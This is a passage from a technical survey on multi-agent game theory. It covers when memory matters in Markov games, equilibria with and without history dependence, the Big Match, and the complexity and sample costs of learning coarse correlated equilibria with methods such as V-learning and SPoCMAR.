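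Their small example has two steps. In step one, the agent chooses A, which leads to state 2 or 3 with equal chance, or B, which leads to state 1 or 2 with equal chance. In step two, the agent can bet on state 2, which earns 2 if the state is 2 and loses 2 otherwise, or pass, which loses 1 in state 2 and nothing otherwise. (The full game has another action at each step, which the agent never needs.) The adversary may report state 1 as 1 or 2, state 2 as 2 or 3, and state 3 as 3 or 1.

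The adversary wants state 2 to look like the alternative. It can always report 3 after A and always report 2 after B. The reports then contain no information, and the best the agent can do is bet every time and earn 0 on average. This policy requires the adversary to remember whether the agent chose A or B, because it must report state 2 differently in the two cases. Without memory, its best policy is to report state 1 as 2, state 3 truthfully, and state 2 as 2 or 3 with equal probability. The agent then recognises state 2 in a quarter of all episodes and earns 2 by betting in them. In the rest, it passes and loses 1/3 on average, so it earns 1/4 on average overall.

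Memory also matters for the agent. To guarantee 1/4 against any memoryless adversary, it can choose A or B with equal probability, then bet only when the report is 2 if it chose A, and only when the report is 3 if it chose B. It then never bets in state 1 or 3, and it bets half the time in state 2, whichever report the adversary sends. The agent has to remember its first choice because it responds differently to the same report after A and after B. Equivalently, it can pick one of two Markov policies at random before play.

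A single Markov policy can't guarantee more than 0. Let m be the smaller of its probabilities of betting after a report of 2 and after a report of 3. State 2 comes up half the time, and the adversary can then send the report that makes a bet less likely, so these episodes contribute (3m − 1)/2 to the expected payoff. In the other half, the adversary can report 2 in state 1 and 3 in state 3, so these episodes contribute at most −m. The total is at most (m − 1)/2, which is never positive.

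| What the agent can guarantee | Adversary without memory | Adversary with memory |
|---|---|---|
| One Markov policy | 0 | 0 |
| A policy with memory | 1/4 | 0 |

Kaplowitz and colleagues give 1/4 as the value of the game when both sides use Markov policies, which is correct if the agent may draw its policy at random before play. If each side has to use a single Markov policy, the game has no equilibrium, because the agent can guarantee only 0 while the adversary can't hold it below 1/4. The paper lists a Markov equilibrium in which the agent chooses A and bets only on a report of 2. This policy earns 1/4 against the adversary's coin, but it loses on average if the adversary always reports state 2 as 3.

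Giving both sides memory hurts the agent in this game, but it helped in a 12-step version of the Atari game Freeway with two easily confused starting positions. There, the agent's value was 0.857 without an adversary, 0.817 when both sides had memory and 0.759 when neither did, although the last figure comes from an approximate method. Memory lets the agent notice inconsistent reports, but it also lets the adversary adapt its reports to what the agent has done, and which effect is larger depends on the game.

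Kaplowitz and colleagues compute equilibria with memory by splitting each step in two, so that the adversary first chooses a report and the agent then acts. They solve the result as a game in which only one side sees the state. The computation takes 20 to 30 times longer for every two steps added. Random games with eight steps took about 52 seconds, and one with ten steps and 3.1 million states took 2,200 seconds.

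They also prove that, even with memory, there may be no single policy that is optimal from every starting state. When the agent sees the state, backward planning finds one. Their proof uses a game with three states, rewards that average at most 1 a step and a discount factor of 0.99, so no policy earns more than 100. Always playing the first action guarantees 100 from states 2 and 3 but earns nothing from state 1. Choosing actions by coin toss earns 50 from every state. A policy that is optimal everywhere would therefore have to guarantee 100 from state 3 and at least 50 from state 1.

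To earn anything from state 1 when the reports are honest, this policy must at some point play the second action with positive probability after consecutive reports of state 1. An adversary that starts in state 3 can send the same reports. The agent then sometimes plays the second action in state 3, where it earns nothing, so its expected total falls below 100. Memory doesn't help, because the adversary can fake the entire history the agent relies on. If the agent knows the probabilities of the starting states, an equilibrium does exist, and the agent's equilibrium policy gives the best guarantee for those probabilities.

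## Nash equilibria in Markov policies, and what memory adds

Much of the theory of Markov games covers only equilibria in Markov policies, even though a best response can need memory. This is reasonable because in a Nash equilibrium each opponent plays one fixed policy, and the players randomise independently. If all the policies are Markov, each player faces an ordinary Markov decision process, where memory doesn't help.

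A profile of Markov policies is therefore a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by switching to another Markov policy, and it remains one when the players can use any amount of memory.

This argument doesn't cover mixtures of Markov policies. Suppose two players play two rounds, choosing action 1 or 2 in each. Player 1 earns 1 when the actions match, and player 2 earns 1 when they differ. Before play, each tosses a coin to decide whether to play action 1 twice or action 2 twice. Against this mixture, any Markov policy produces one match on average, so neither player gains by switching to one. But player 1 can get 1.5 matches on average by playing in round two whatever player 2 played in round one. The two mixtures are therefore in equilibrium only if neither player can use memory. If the players toss a new coin in each round, they are in equilibrium with or without memory.

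Zhu and Lin point out that Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium when each player mixes over a fixed, finite list of policies, but they doubt this is useful. Such an equilibrium only ensures that no player gains by changing how it chooses from its own list.

### Why Markov equilibria exist

With a finite horizon, backward induction finds a Markov equilibrium. At the last step, each state is a one-shot game, and Nash's theorem gives it at least one equilibrium, possibly randomised. Choose one for each state and write Vᵢ(H, s) for what player i earns in it. At any earlier step h, the players in state s face a one-shot game with payoffs

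rᵢ(h, s, a) + Σ P(s′ | h, s, a) · Vᵢ(h + 1, s′), summing over s′.

We choose an equilibrium of this game too, and continue back to step 1. The resulting policies depend only on the step and the state, and they form an equilibrium from every step and state onwards.

A game can have several Markov equilibria with different payoffs. Suppose the two shops have the same payoffs. In a busy week twelve, the last week, each shop does best to match the other's price. Against a high price, a high price earns 10 and a low price earns 7. Against a low price, a low price earns 5 and a high price earns 4. Both charging high is therefore an equilibrium, as is both charging low, and in a third equilibrium each shop charges high with probability 1/4. If the shops expect high prices in week twelve, a busy town that week is worth 10 to each. In a busy week eleven, a low price then earns a total of 14 over the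 two weeks whatever the rival does, and a high price earns 11, so both charge low. If they expect low prices in week twelve, a busy town that week is worth only 5, and both charging high in a busy week eleven is also an equilibrium, worth 10.5 to each over the two weeks.

The discounted game has no last step to start from, so Fink's existence theorem, which Takahashi also proved in 1964, needs a different argument. Zhu and Lin use a map that adjusts all the policies at once. For each state and action, the map computes how much a player would gain by taking that action once and then following its current policy. It adds any positive gain to the action's probability and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the map leaves at least one set of policies unchanged.

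Those policies are an equilibrium. A policy's value in a state is the average of the values of the actions it uses, so at least one of those actions has no positive gain. If any other action had a positive gain, the rescaling would lower this action's probability. Its probability stays the same, so every gain must be zero. No player can then do better by changing one action, and in a discounted game this implies that no player can do better by changing its whole policy.

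The same proof works if the states are enlarged to include the last m steps, so Zhu and Lin conclude that an equilibrium in m-memory policies exists for every m. Existence alone adds little, because players can ignore their memory, which makes any stationary equilibrium an m-memory equilibrium too. Zhu and Lin note that any payoff from an m-memory equilibrium is also available with longer memory, so the important question is whether memory adds new payoffs.

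### Cooperation

Memory can add equilibria in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Against a Markov opponent, defecting is best in every round, so in the only Markov equilibrium, both players always defect. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each earns 1 per round.

Grim trigger is a policy that cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. Against it, a player earns 3/(1 − γ) by always cooperating and at most 5 + γ/(1 − γ) by defecting in the first round, so both players using grim trigger is an equilibrium when γ is at least 1/2. Both players using tit-for-tat is also an equilibrium when γ is at least 2/3, because always cooperating is then a best response to tit-for-tat.

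The threat in grim trigger is credible because, after a defection, each player expects the other to defect forever, which makes defecting the best reply. The policies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that they are an equilibrium after every history, including histories that never occur if the players follow them. One round of memory is enough, since each player can follow the rule of cooperating only if both cooperated in the previous round.

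Cooperation disappears if both players know which round is the last, even if they remember every earlier round. Both defect in the last round whatever has happened, so neither can be rewarded or punished there for what it did in the second-to-last round. They therefore defect in that round too, and so on back to the first. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes the same problem for a chain store that tries to deter a series of rivals, which is why it is called the chainstore paradox.

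For repeated games without a known end, the folk theorem describes how much memory can add. A player's payoff is individually rational if it is higher than the lowest payoff the other players can hold that player to. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove that with two players, any individually rational payoffs that can be reached by averaging over the one-shot game's outcomes are the average payoffs of some subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough. With three or more players, they also require the set of possible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players.

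In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can hold the other's payoff to 1 a round. The theorem covers equal cooperation, which earns 3 each, but also very unequal arrangements. For example, player 2 may cooperate in every round while player 1 alternates between cooperating and defecting, so that player 1 averages 4 and player 2 averages 1.5. If either player departs from this pattern, both defect forever. This is an equilibrium if γ is at least about 0.85, because player 2 would get only 1 a round after any departure.

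The condition on dimensions matters because players must be able to punish one player without punishing themselves too much. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which three players each choose 1 or 2. All three earn 1 if their choices agree and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other. But in any round, there is an action that at least two players each choose with probability at least 1/2, so the third can choose it too and earn at least 1/4 on average. No subgame-perfect equilibrium can therefore pay less than 1/4 on average, although every payoff above 0 is individually rational.

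Fudenberg and Maskin also show that a small doubt about the other players' payoffs can restore almost any individually rational outcome in a long finite game. The doubt gives players a reason to protect their reputations, and past actions become evidence about types.

The folk theorem shows which equilibria memory makes possible, but it allows so many that it predicts little about what players will do, and it doesn't explain how they would settle on one.

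### Returning a favour

A finite game can also reward cooperation if the last step has several equilibria. *History Matters*, a paper on AI agents that delegate tasks to each other, gives a two-step example with players A and B. In step one, A can give up 0.1 of its own reward to give B a reward of 1. Step two then begins in one of two states, which are equally likely whatever A did. In either state, B can give A a reward of 9 without reducing its own reward. In one of the two states, B also receives 10 whatever it does.

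If B uses a Markov policy, A's help cannot affect B's later choice, so A never helps. B therefore earns 5 in every Markov equilibrium, and A earns between 0 and 9, depending on how often B rewards it. If B can remember whether A helped, it can choose to reward A only when A did. A then helps, and the expected payoffs are 8.9 for A and 6 for B.

| Deterministic equilibria | A's payoff | B's payoff |
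|---|---|---|
| Markov or with memory | 0, 4.5 or 9 | 5 |
| With memory only | 4.4 or 8.9 | 6 |

Memory helps B and slightly hurts A compared with A's best Markov equilibrium, in which B always rewards A without A having to help. The example also depends on B being able to return the favour without lowering its own payoff. If doing so lowered B's payoff by 0.01, B would refuse in the last step whatever A had done, and A would have no reason to help. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is more robust to such changes, because grim trigger gives both players a strict incentive to keep cooperating whenever γ is above 1/2.

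### Committing to a policy in advance

A player who commits to a policy before play can make threats that it wouldn't later want to carry out. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) studies a principal who pays an agent to act in a Markov decision process. The principal sees the states but not the agent's actions, and can pay the agent but not charge it. It announces its payment policy in advance, and the agent then chooses a best response. Bollini and colleagues prove that a history-dependent payment policy can earn the principal more than any Markov one.

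Suppose an owner hires a manager for two jobs. Working on either job lowers the manager's payoff by 1. The first job succeeds only if the manager works, while the second always succeeds if the manager works and succeeds half the time otherwise. The state at the start of the second job doesn't record how the first went.

The owner has to pay 2 for success on the second job to get the manager to work on it. Working then earns the manager 2 − 1 = 1, the same as not working, and Bollini and colleagues assume that the manager breaks ties in the owner's favour. Under a Markov policy, the owner must also pay 1 for the first job, for a total of 3. An owner with memory can pay nothing for the first job and offer 2 for the second only if the first succeeded. The manager then earns 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 by working on both jobs and at most 0 by neglecting the first, so the owner gets both jobs done for 2.

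The owner has to commit to this. If the first job fails, the owner may still want the second one done properly and be tempted to offer the 2 anyway. Bollini and colleagues note that related papers require the principal's contracts to be optimal in every state as play proceeds. This rules out such threats, so those papers can consider only Markov policies.

The best Markov payment policy is also hard to find. Bollini and colleagues prove that, for some constant δ > 0, it is NP-hard to compute a Markov policy that earns at least a share 1 − δ of what the best one earns. But they show how to compute a near-optimal history-dependent policy in polynomial time, so the better policy is easier to compute, as in the game built from a 3-SAT formula.

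Their method replaces the history with a promise, which is the total the agent can expect from now on, net of costs, if it follows the recommended actions. In the example, the promise at the start of the second job is 1 if the first succeeded and 0 if it failed. The principal needs to know only the step, the state and the current promise. The algorithm works backwards and, for each promise on a grid, finds the contracts that are best for the principal while roughly keeping that promise.

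Because the grid is approximate, the agent might gain a small amount ε by ignoring a recommendation. The algorithm fixes this by moving every payment a fraction √ε of the way towards the principal's reward, which brings the agent's interests closer to the principal's. Over H steps, this reduces the principal's total reward by at most (H + 1)√ε. With 12 steps and ε = 0.0001, the loss is at most 0.13 out of a possible total of 12.

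### The case for ignoring the past

Economists often choose Markov equilibria even though they know what memory can add. Maskin and Tirole (2001) give the best-known defence in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium*. They derive the states from the game instead of taking them as given. They group histories so that if the other players treat histories in the same group alike, each player faces the same decision problem after every history in a group. The coarsest such grouping defines the payoff-relevant history. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which all players condition only on it.

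In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all histories of the same length fall into one group, because a player can ignore past defections if the other player does. Under grim trigger, each player pays attention to past defections only because the other does, which Maskin and Tirole call bootstrapping. Markov policies avoid bootstrapping, and Maskin and Tirole regard them as the simplest form of behaviour consistent with rationality.

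They also argue that players should let bygones be bygones, playing two situations the same way if the remaining choices and payoffs are the same, and that minor causes should have minor effects. Their practical reasons for using Markov equilibria are that these narrow down the predictions, isolate the effect of each state variable, and leave fewer parameters to estimate. Researchers can also use statistical tests and experiments to check whether people behave this way.

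The principle about minor causes raises a difficulty for the definition. If a past action changes later payoffs by a millionth, it becomes payoff-relevant, and a Markov policy may respond to it with an arbitrarily large change in behavior. A tiny change to a game can thus make the Markov restriction meaningless. Maskin and Tirole reply that we should look only at equilibria close to the Markov equilibria of the original game. They prove that, for almost all games, such equilibria exist when the payoffs change slightly.

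Rubinstein objects, in a passage Maskin and Tirole quote, that Markov policies make players' beliefs strangely passive. Suppose one bargainer's policy is always to demand half, but it has demanded 60% in seventeen rounds in a row. The other bargainer must still expect it to demand half in the eighteenth. Maskin and Tirole answer that this describes a game in which players are unsure of each other's preferences. A Markov policy in such a game should depend on beliefs about the other player's type, which change with experience. Policies can then depend on past play through the belief state, but only if the model includes the uncertainty from the start.

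Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, give a reason other than simplicity to focus on Markov equilibria. They assume that only one player moves at a time, and that every player except possibly one lives for a limited time and can't see far into the past. They call an equilibrium purifiable if some nearby behaviour is an equilibrium when each player's payoffs receive small private random shocks. Under these assumptions, they show that every purifiable equilibrium is Markov.

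They illustrate this with a chain store that faces a new rival in every period. Each rival sees only what happened in the previous period and decides whether to enter. If it enters, the store either fights or accommodates. Suppose the store earns 1 if the rival stays out, 0 if it accommodates and −1 if it fights, with γ = 0.8. In one equilibrium, no rival ever enters. The store would fight an entrant with probability 1/2, which makes the rivals indifferent between entering and staying out. They stay out unless the store accommodated in the previous period, in which case they enter with probability 0.625. This makes the store indifferent too, because fighting and accommodating are each worth 3.

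Small payoff shocks eliminate this equilibrium. The next rival will see only the current period, so the store gains nothing by conditioning on earlier periods, and a shock breaks any indifference. Each rival therefore expects the same response from the store whatever happened in the previous period, and because its own shock also breaks any indifference, its decision to enter doesn't depend on that period either. Fighting then deters no one, so the store accommodates and every rival enters. Likewise, in the delegation example, player B's choice to return the favour would depend on the shock and not on what A did.

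The result doesn't extend to games in which players move simultaneously, as they do in a Markov game. Bhaskar and colleagues give a version of the chain-store game in which the rival and the store move simultaneously. In the first period, the rival stays out and the store is set to fight. They repeat this if both did so in the previous period. Otherwise, the rival enters and the store accommodates. If the store is patient enough, both strictly prefer to follow these policies, so the equilibrium survives small shocks. Yet in the only Markov perfect equilibrium, every rival enters. Grim trigger survives small shocks for the same reason.

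Bhaskar and colleagues think their argument is strongest for decisions that firms plausibly make in turn, such as investment and market entry, and weaker for price competition.

A separate criticism is that any policy becomes Markov if the state records enough of the past. *History Matters* gives each agent a balance of virtual money that changes with past dealings, so a policy based on current balances can still reward past help. Under Maskin and Tirole's definition, a record that doesn't affect payoffs or available actions isn't part of the state. Bhaskar and colleagues find that the chain-store equilibrium still doesn't survive small shocks when only the previous period's outcome is added to the state. Deterrence does survive when the state includes a permanent mark showing whether the store has ever accommodated, because players can then respond to events that happened arbitrarily long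 ago.

### The Big Match

The equilibria so far rely on a finite horizon or on discounting. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, these conditions also ensure that some Markov policy secures the value of the game, the most a player can guarantee. Shapley's backward method treats each state as a one-shot zero-sum game, and the player mixes its actions to guarantee that game's value. The guarantee holds after every history, so the opponent gains nothing from memory. *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs* notes that dynamic programming finds such a policy in polynomial time when the horizon is finite.

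The Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957, shows what happens without these conditions. At every stage, player 2 chooses 0 or 1 and player 1 tries to predict the choice, earning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Play continues as long as player 1 predicts 0, but the first time it predicts 1, that stage's payoff repeats in every later stage.

With k stages left, including the current one, player 1 should predict 1 with probability 1/(k + 1). It then expects a total of k/2 whatever player 2 does:

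- If player 2 chooses 0, the expected total is k/(k + 1) · [1 + (k − 1)/2] = k/2.
- If player 2 chooses 1, it is 1/(k + 1) · k + k/(k + 1) · (k − 1)/2 = k/2.

In the discounted game, player 1 can guarantee an average of 1/2 per stage by predicting 1 with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) at every stage. This probability is 1/11 when γ = 0.9. Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by tossing a fair coin at every stage, so the value of the game is 1/2.

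To use these policies, player 1 must know how long the game will last or how much the future counts. Suppose instead that it wants to do well on average in every sufficiently long game. A Markov policy fixes in advance how likely player 1 is to bet at each stage, and the probability that it bets after stage N shrinks to zero as N grows. Player 2 can choose an N large enough to make this probability tiny, then play 0 up to stage N and 1 from then on. Player 1 loses any bet it makes by stage N. If it hasn't bet by then, it almost certainly never will, so it predicts wrongly at every later stage. Its long-run average payoff is close to zero.

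With long-run average payoffs, the Big Match has no exact or approximate equilibrium in Markov policies, because player 2 can hold player 1's payoff close to 0 whenever player 1 uses a Markov policy, but player 1 can earn at least 1/2 against any known Markov policy of player 2.

Player 1 doesn't need memory if it knows that player 2 is stationary. It can bet in the first stage with probability 1/2 and otherwise predict 0 forever. If player 2 chooses 1 with probability p at every stage, player 1 expects p/2 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2. *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025) shows that memory can be necessary in a version of the game where player 2 has one extra action. The value is still 1/2, but no single Markov policy gets close to it for every discount factor near 1, even against stationary opponents. Player 1 has a Markov best response to each stationary opponent, but it doesn't know which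 opponent it faces.

In 1968, Blackwell and Ferguson found a policy for the original game that uses the whole history. Let d be the number of times player 2 has chosen 0 minus the number of times it has chosen 1. As *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2019) describes it, player 1 bets with probability 1/(d + M + 1)², where M is a fixed whole number. When player 2 has mostly chosen 0, player 1 has earned well by predicting 0, so it rarely bets. Player 1 has done badly if player 2 has mostly chosen 1, and it becomes more likely to bet as d falls, betting for certain at d = −M.

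This policy guarantees a long-run average payoff of at least M/(2(M + 1)), which is 0.45 for M = 9 and 0.495 for M = 99. With M = 9, if player 2 always chooses 0, player 1 has only a 0.1 probability of ever betting and so earns 0.9. If player 2 always chooses 1, player 1 bets within ten stages and wins.

The count d can take more and more values as the game goes on. Later work addressed how much of this memory player 1 needs.

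| What player 1's policy can use | Long-run average it can guarantee |
|---|---|
| The stage number only | 0 |
| Finite memory, no stage number | 0 |
| The stage number and finite memory that player 2 can follow | 0 |
| The stage number and two hidden memory states | Nearly 1/2 |
| An unlimited count, no stage number | Nearly 1/2 |

The fourth row is a theorem from *The Big Match with a Clock and a Bit of Memory* (Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Neyman, 2023), which settled a long-standing question. The policy divides the game into longer and longer blocks of stages. In each block, player 1 tests how often predicting 0 would be correct, and is likely to bet only if it rarely would be. Player 1 uses the clock to track its place in the block and the two memory states to store the result of the test.

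Player 1 must update this memory at random, so that player 2 can't work out which memory state it is in. Suppose instead that player 1 has finite memory and no clock, and player 2 can follow its memory. Call a memory state timid if player 1 would never bet from then on as long as player 2 kept choosing 0. Player 2 can choose 1 whenever player 1 is in a timid state, and 0 otherwise. In a timid state, player 1 predicts 0 and earns nothing. From any other state, it may eventually bet while player 2 is choosing 0, and lose. Since there are finitely many states, the chance that a visit to one of these other states leads to a losing bet can't shrink towards zero. So player 1 either makes a losing bet eventually or ends up in timid states for good, and its long-run average payoff is 0.

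*Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) proves that finite memory the opponent can follow is still not enough when the player also has a clock, but that slowly growing memory is enough, even if the opponent can follow it. In every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions, a player without a clock can come as close as it likes to the value in all sufficiently long games. With high probability, the number of memory states it uses grows only with the logarithm of the number of stages. Earlier policies for general games needed a number of memory states proportional to the number of stages. The improvement again depends on random updates, since in the Big Match a player without a clock who updates its memory deterministically needs a number of memory states proportional to the number of stages to guarantee anything above zero.

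## Correlated equilibria built from many policies

No known polynomial-time algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium in general, even in two-player one-shot games. Algorithms for games with several players therefore usually aim for equilibria in which players coordinate through shared randomness, such as a coin flip they all see.

The weakest of the common kinds is the coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). It is a probability distribution P over joint policies such that, for every player i and every policy πᵢ′ it could use instead,

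Vᵢ(πᵢ′, P₋ᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(P).

Player i has to commit to πᵢ′ without seeing the draw, while the others still follow their part of it, denoted P₋ᵢ. In an ε-CCE, no player can gain more than ε by deviating like this. Every Nash equilibrium is a CCE. In a one-shot game, a linear program finds a CCE quickly. It has one variable for the probability of each joint action and one constraint for each action a player might commit to.

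### Fresh draws and a single draw

Two drivers reach a narrow bridge at the same moment every day, and each can go or wait. If both wait, each earns 4. If only one goes, that driver earns 5 and the other 1. If both go, they earn nothing. A signal tells both to wait, only driver 1 to go, or only driver 2 to go, each with probability 1/3.

A driver who obeys the signal earns (4 + 5 + 1)/3 = 10/3 a day on average. A driver who ignores it and always goes also earns 10/3, because the other driver waits two thirds of the time. Always waiting earns 3. The signal is therefore a CCE of the one-day game.

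Now suppose the drivers meet on 12 days. If the signal is drawn afresh each morning, obeying earns 40 in total, and earlier days don't help a driver predict the next one. If the signal is drawn once and repeated for all 12 days, obeying still earns 40, and no Markov policy earns more. But a driver with memory can go on the first day, see what the other does, and from then on go if the other waited and wait if the other went. That earns 10/3 on the first day and 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 1 = 11/3 on each later day, or 43.67 in total, so the repeated draw is not a CCE.

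If the players draw fresh shared randomness at every step and state, they follow a joint Markov policy σ(a | h, s), and an equilibrium of this form is a Markov CCE. The others' action probabilities then depend only on the step and the state, so no deviation does better than the best Markov one. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) therefore considers only Markov deviations. If the players instead draw a whole policy profile before play, a deviator can infer the draw from past play, so the definition of CCE has to cover deviations with memory, as Foster and colleagues' definition does.

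Like Markov Nash equilibria, Markov CCEs can't reward or punish past behaviour, so the only Markov CCE in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. *Value-Set Iteration* (2025) notes that stationary correlated equilibria can miss the best outcomes because tit-for-tat needs memory.

### V-learning

If the players know the game and its horizon is finite, backward induction finds a Markov CCE the same way it finds a Markov Nash equilibrium, except that it solves the one-shot game at each state with a linear program.

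If the players don't know the game, they have to learn it by playing, which is hard when there are many joint actions. Ten players with ten actions each have 10 billion joint actions in every state. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids this problem by having each player learn on its own, without seeing the others' actions.

Each player keeps three things for every step h and state s: a policy, a visit counter and an estimate of how much it can still earn. The estimate starts at the maximum, H + 1 − h. The player also runs a separate bandit algorithm for each step and state, a method for choosing repeatedly among actions when one sees only the reward of the action taken. At every step of every training episode, the player does the following:

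1. It draws an action from its current policy for this step and state, then sees its reward r and the next state s′.
2. It moves its estimate towards r plus its estimate for s′ plus a small bonus for exploration, giving the new figure weight (H + 1)/(H + t) on the t-th visit.
3. It reports r plus the estimate for s′ to the bandit algorithm, which adjusts the policy.

During training, every player uses Markov policies and randomises independently. The weights favour recent visits. With H = 2, the weights after three visits are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, from oldest to most recent.

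After T episodes, the players turn the record of their training into a joint policy. They use a common random seed to draw one training episode k. At each step, they draw one of the episodes before k that visited the current state at this step, using the weights above. Each player then samples its own action from the policy it had in that episode, which becomes the new k. Because all players see the same states and share the seed, they always draw the same episode.

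The resulting policy depends on the history. Suppose two shops trained for 100 episodes, and the town was busy in week two only in the first 50. If the town is busy in week two when the shops run the output policy, they jump to one of those 50 episodes and take their week-three prices from an even earlier one. If week two is quiet, their week-three prices may come from near the end of training. The shops can therefore set different prices in the same week-three state.

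The jumps make the estimates accurate, apart from the bonuses and sampling error, because they reproduce the play that the estimates describe. When a player updated its estimate for a state, it used that episode's estimate for the next state, which was in turn based on still earlier policies.

A deviator with memory could learn something about the draws, but this wouldn't help much. Even if it learned after every step which episode the others had drawn, it would have to act at the next state before seeing the new draw. The bandit algorithm ensures that no single action would have done much better than the player's own policies across those weighted visits, and backward induction extends this to whole policies. If the players instead drew one training episode and replayed all its policies, a deviator could identify the draw and exploit it for the rest of the episode, as in the bridge game.

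Up to logarithmic factors, V-learning finds an ε-CCE in H⁵SA/ε² episodes, where A is the largest number of actions any one player has. Any algorithm needs at least about H³SA/ε² episodes. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) independently reached the same upper bound with a similar method. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a version of V-learning that updates in stages, and *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) adapts that version to games in which a player's reward depends on the other players only through an aggregate of their actions.

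In two-player zero-sum games, a small change lets V-learning output Markov policies. The players never raise their value estimates, and each player averages its training policies at each state. This works because all Nash equilibria of such a game have the same value, so an estimate that starts too high can only get closer to that value by falling.

### Learning a Markov CCE

V-learning's output is not Markov because the players learn all the steps at once. While they learn what to do at step 3, their behaviour at step 4 keeps changing, so each step-3 policy suits only the step-4 behaviour they had when they learned it.

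Daskalakis and colleagues' algorithm, SPoCMAR, learns the steps in reverse. The players first fix their behaviour at the last step, then learn the step before it against that fixed continuation, and work back to the first step. At each step and state, the frequencies of the joint actions they played form a distribution, and these distributions together form a Markov policy.

It is hard for the players to reach the states of step h before they have learned the earlier steps. SPoCMAR keeps a collection of policies that reach various states reasonably often, and replays them to get there. It treats poorly explored states as if they gave the maximum reward, which encourages the players to visit them. When a new policy reaches more states, SPoCMAR adds it to the collection and restarts the backward pass.

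The number of episodes SPoCMAR needs also does not depend on the number of joint actions, but it grows as H¹⁰S³A/ε³. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023) reduced the dependence on ε to 1/ε², again by replaying earlier policies. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (2024) gives H⁶S²A/ε² as the best bound known at that time for games with few states.

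The table shows these bounds for ten players, with H = S = A = 10 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Output | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier centralised method, H⁴S²Aⁿ/ε² | Markov | 10¹⁸ |
| SPoCMAR | Markov | 10¹⁷ |
| Best bound for a Markov CCE by 2024 | Markov | 10¹¹ |
| V-learning | History-dependent | 10⁹ |

These are worst-case guarantees, and real games may need far fewer episodes. Under these bounds, learning a Markov CCE takes about 100 times as many episodes as learning a history-dependent one, and the gap grows in proportion to H and S.

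### Why a CCE without a clock is hard to find

A stationary Markov CCE of a discounted game uses a single joint distribution for each state. One always exists, because a stationary Nash equilibrium does. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game. Their result holds for two players, a discount factor of 1/2 and a constant error tolerance.

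The proof uses turn-based games, in which only one player's action matters in each state. Shared randomness is useless in these games because there is nobody to coordinate with, so every CCE amounts to a Nash equilibrium. The construction represents numbers between 0 and 1 as the probabilities that players choose a certain action. Small groups of states act as circuit gates by giving players a reason to choose probabilities that satisfy them. An equilibrium therefore solves the circuit, and solving such circuits is PPAD-hard.

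For constant error, this proof covers equilibria in which no player can gain from any starting state. If the condition has to hold only on average over starting states, the result for constant error depends on an unproved conjecture, but the result for an error that shrinks as the number of states grows does not.

A policy that may use the step number is much easier to find. If we plan log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) steps by backward induction and play arbitrarily afterwards, each player loses at most about ε. With γ = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, ten steps are enough. Requiring the same behaviour at every visit to a state makes the problem hard because there is no last step to work backwards from.

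*The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) proves that finding a stationary Nash equilibrium of a discounted game is also in PPAD. In this sense, adding states doesn't make the problem harder than it is for a one-shot game. The paper also gives conditions on the rewards under which turn-based games become easy to solve.

*The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem stays PPAD-complete when one player controls all the transitions and both affect the rewards. The equilibria of these games can be correlated, unlike those of turn-based games, which rule out coordination. In the paper's construction, the second player earns 1 for matching the controller's action, so it copies the controller, whose choices implement the gates.

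In the same games, a CCE in which a common seed selects a whole profile of stationary policies is easy to compute. Only the controller's policy affects how often each state occurs. The controller's payoff is therefore linear in how often it takes each action in each state, and the other player's payoff is linear in its own policy, so standard no-regret methods can find such a CCE.

But Farina and colleagues define this easier equilibrium by letting players choose only among stationary policies. The bridge game played forever is a single-controller game because it has only one state, and drawing once and keeping the result forever satisfies the definition. A driver with memory can still exploit that draw, so the easier equilibrium is weaker as well as richer.

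Park, Zhang and Ozdaglar's *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* studies games in which players on a network interact in pairs and the players' rewards in each state add up to zero. In these games, the players' individual action probabilities in a Markov CCE form a Nash equilibrium. But finding a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard unless the network is a star, with one player connected to all the others.

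### When players read their whole policy in advance

A correlated equilibrium is stricter than a CCE. A mediator draws a joint action and privately recommends each player's part to that player, and no player gains by disobeying after seeing its recommendation. The bridge signal passes this test. A driver told to go knows the other will wait, and a driver told to wait earns 2.5 on average with either action.

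In a Markov game, players might learn each recommendation only on reaching the state it applies to, or receive the whole policy before play. Anagnostides and colleagues study normal-form correlated equilibria, where players receive the whole policy in advance. They give the example of vehicles that receive complete routing policies before departure.

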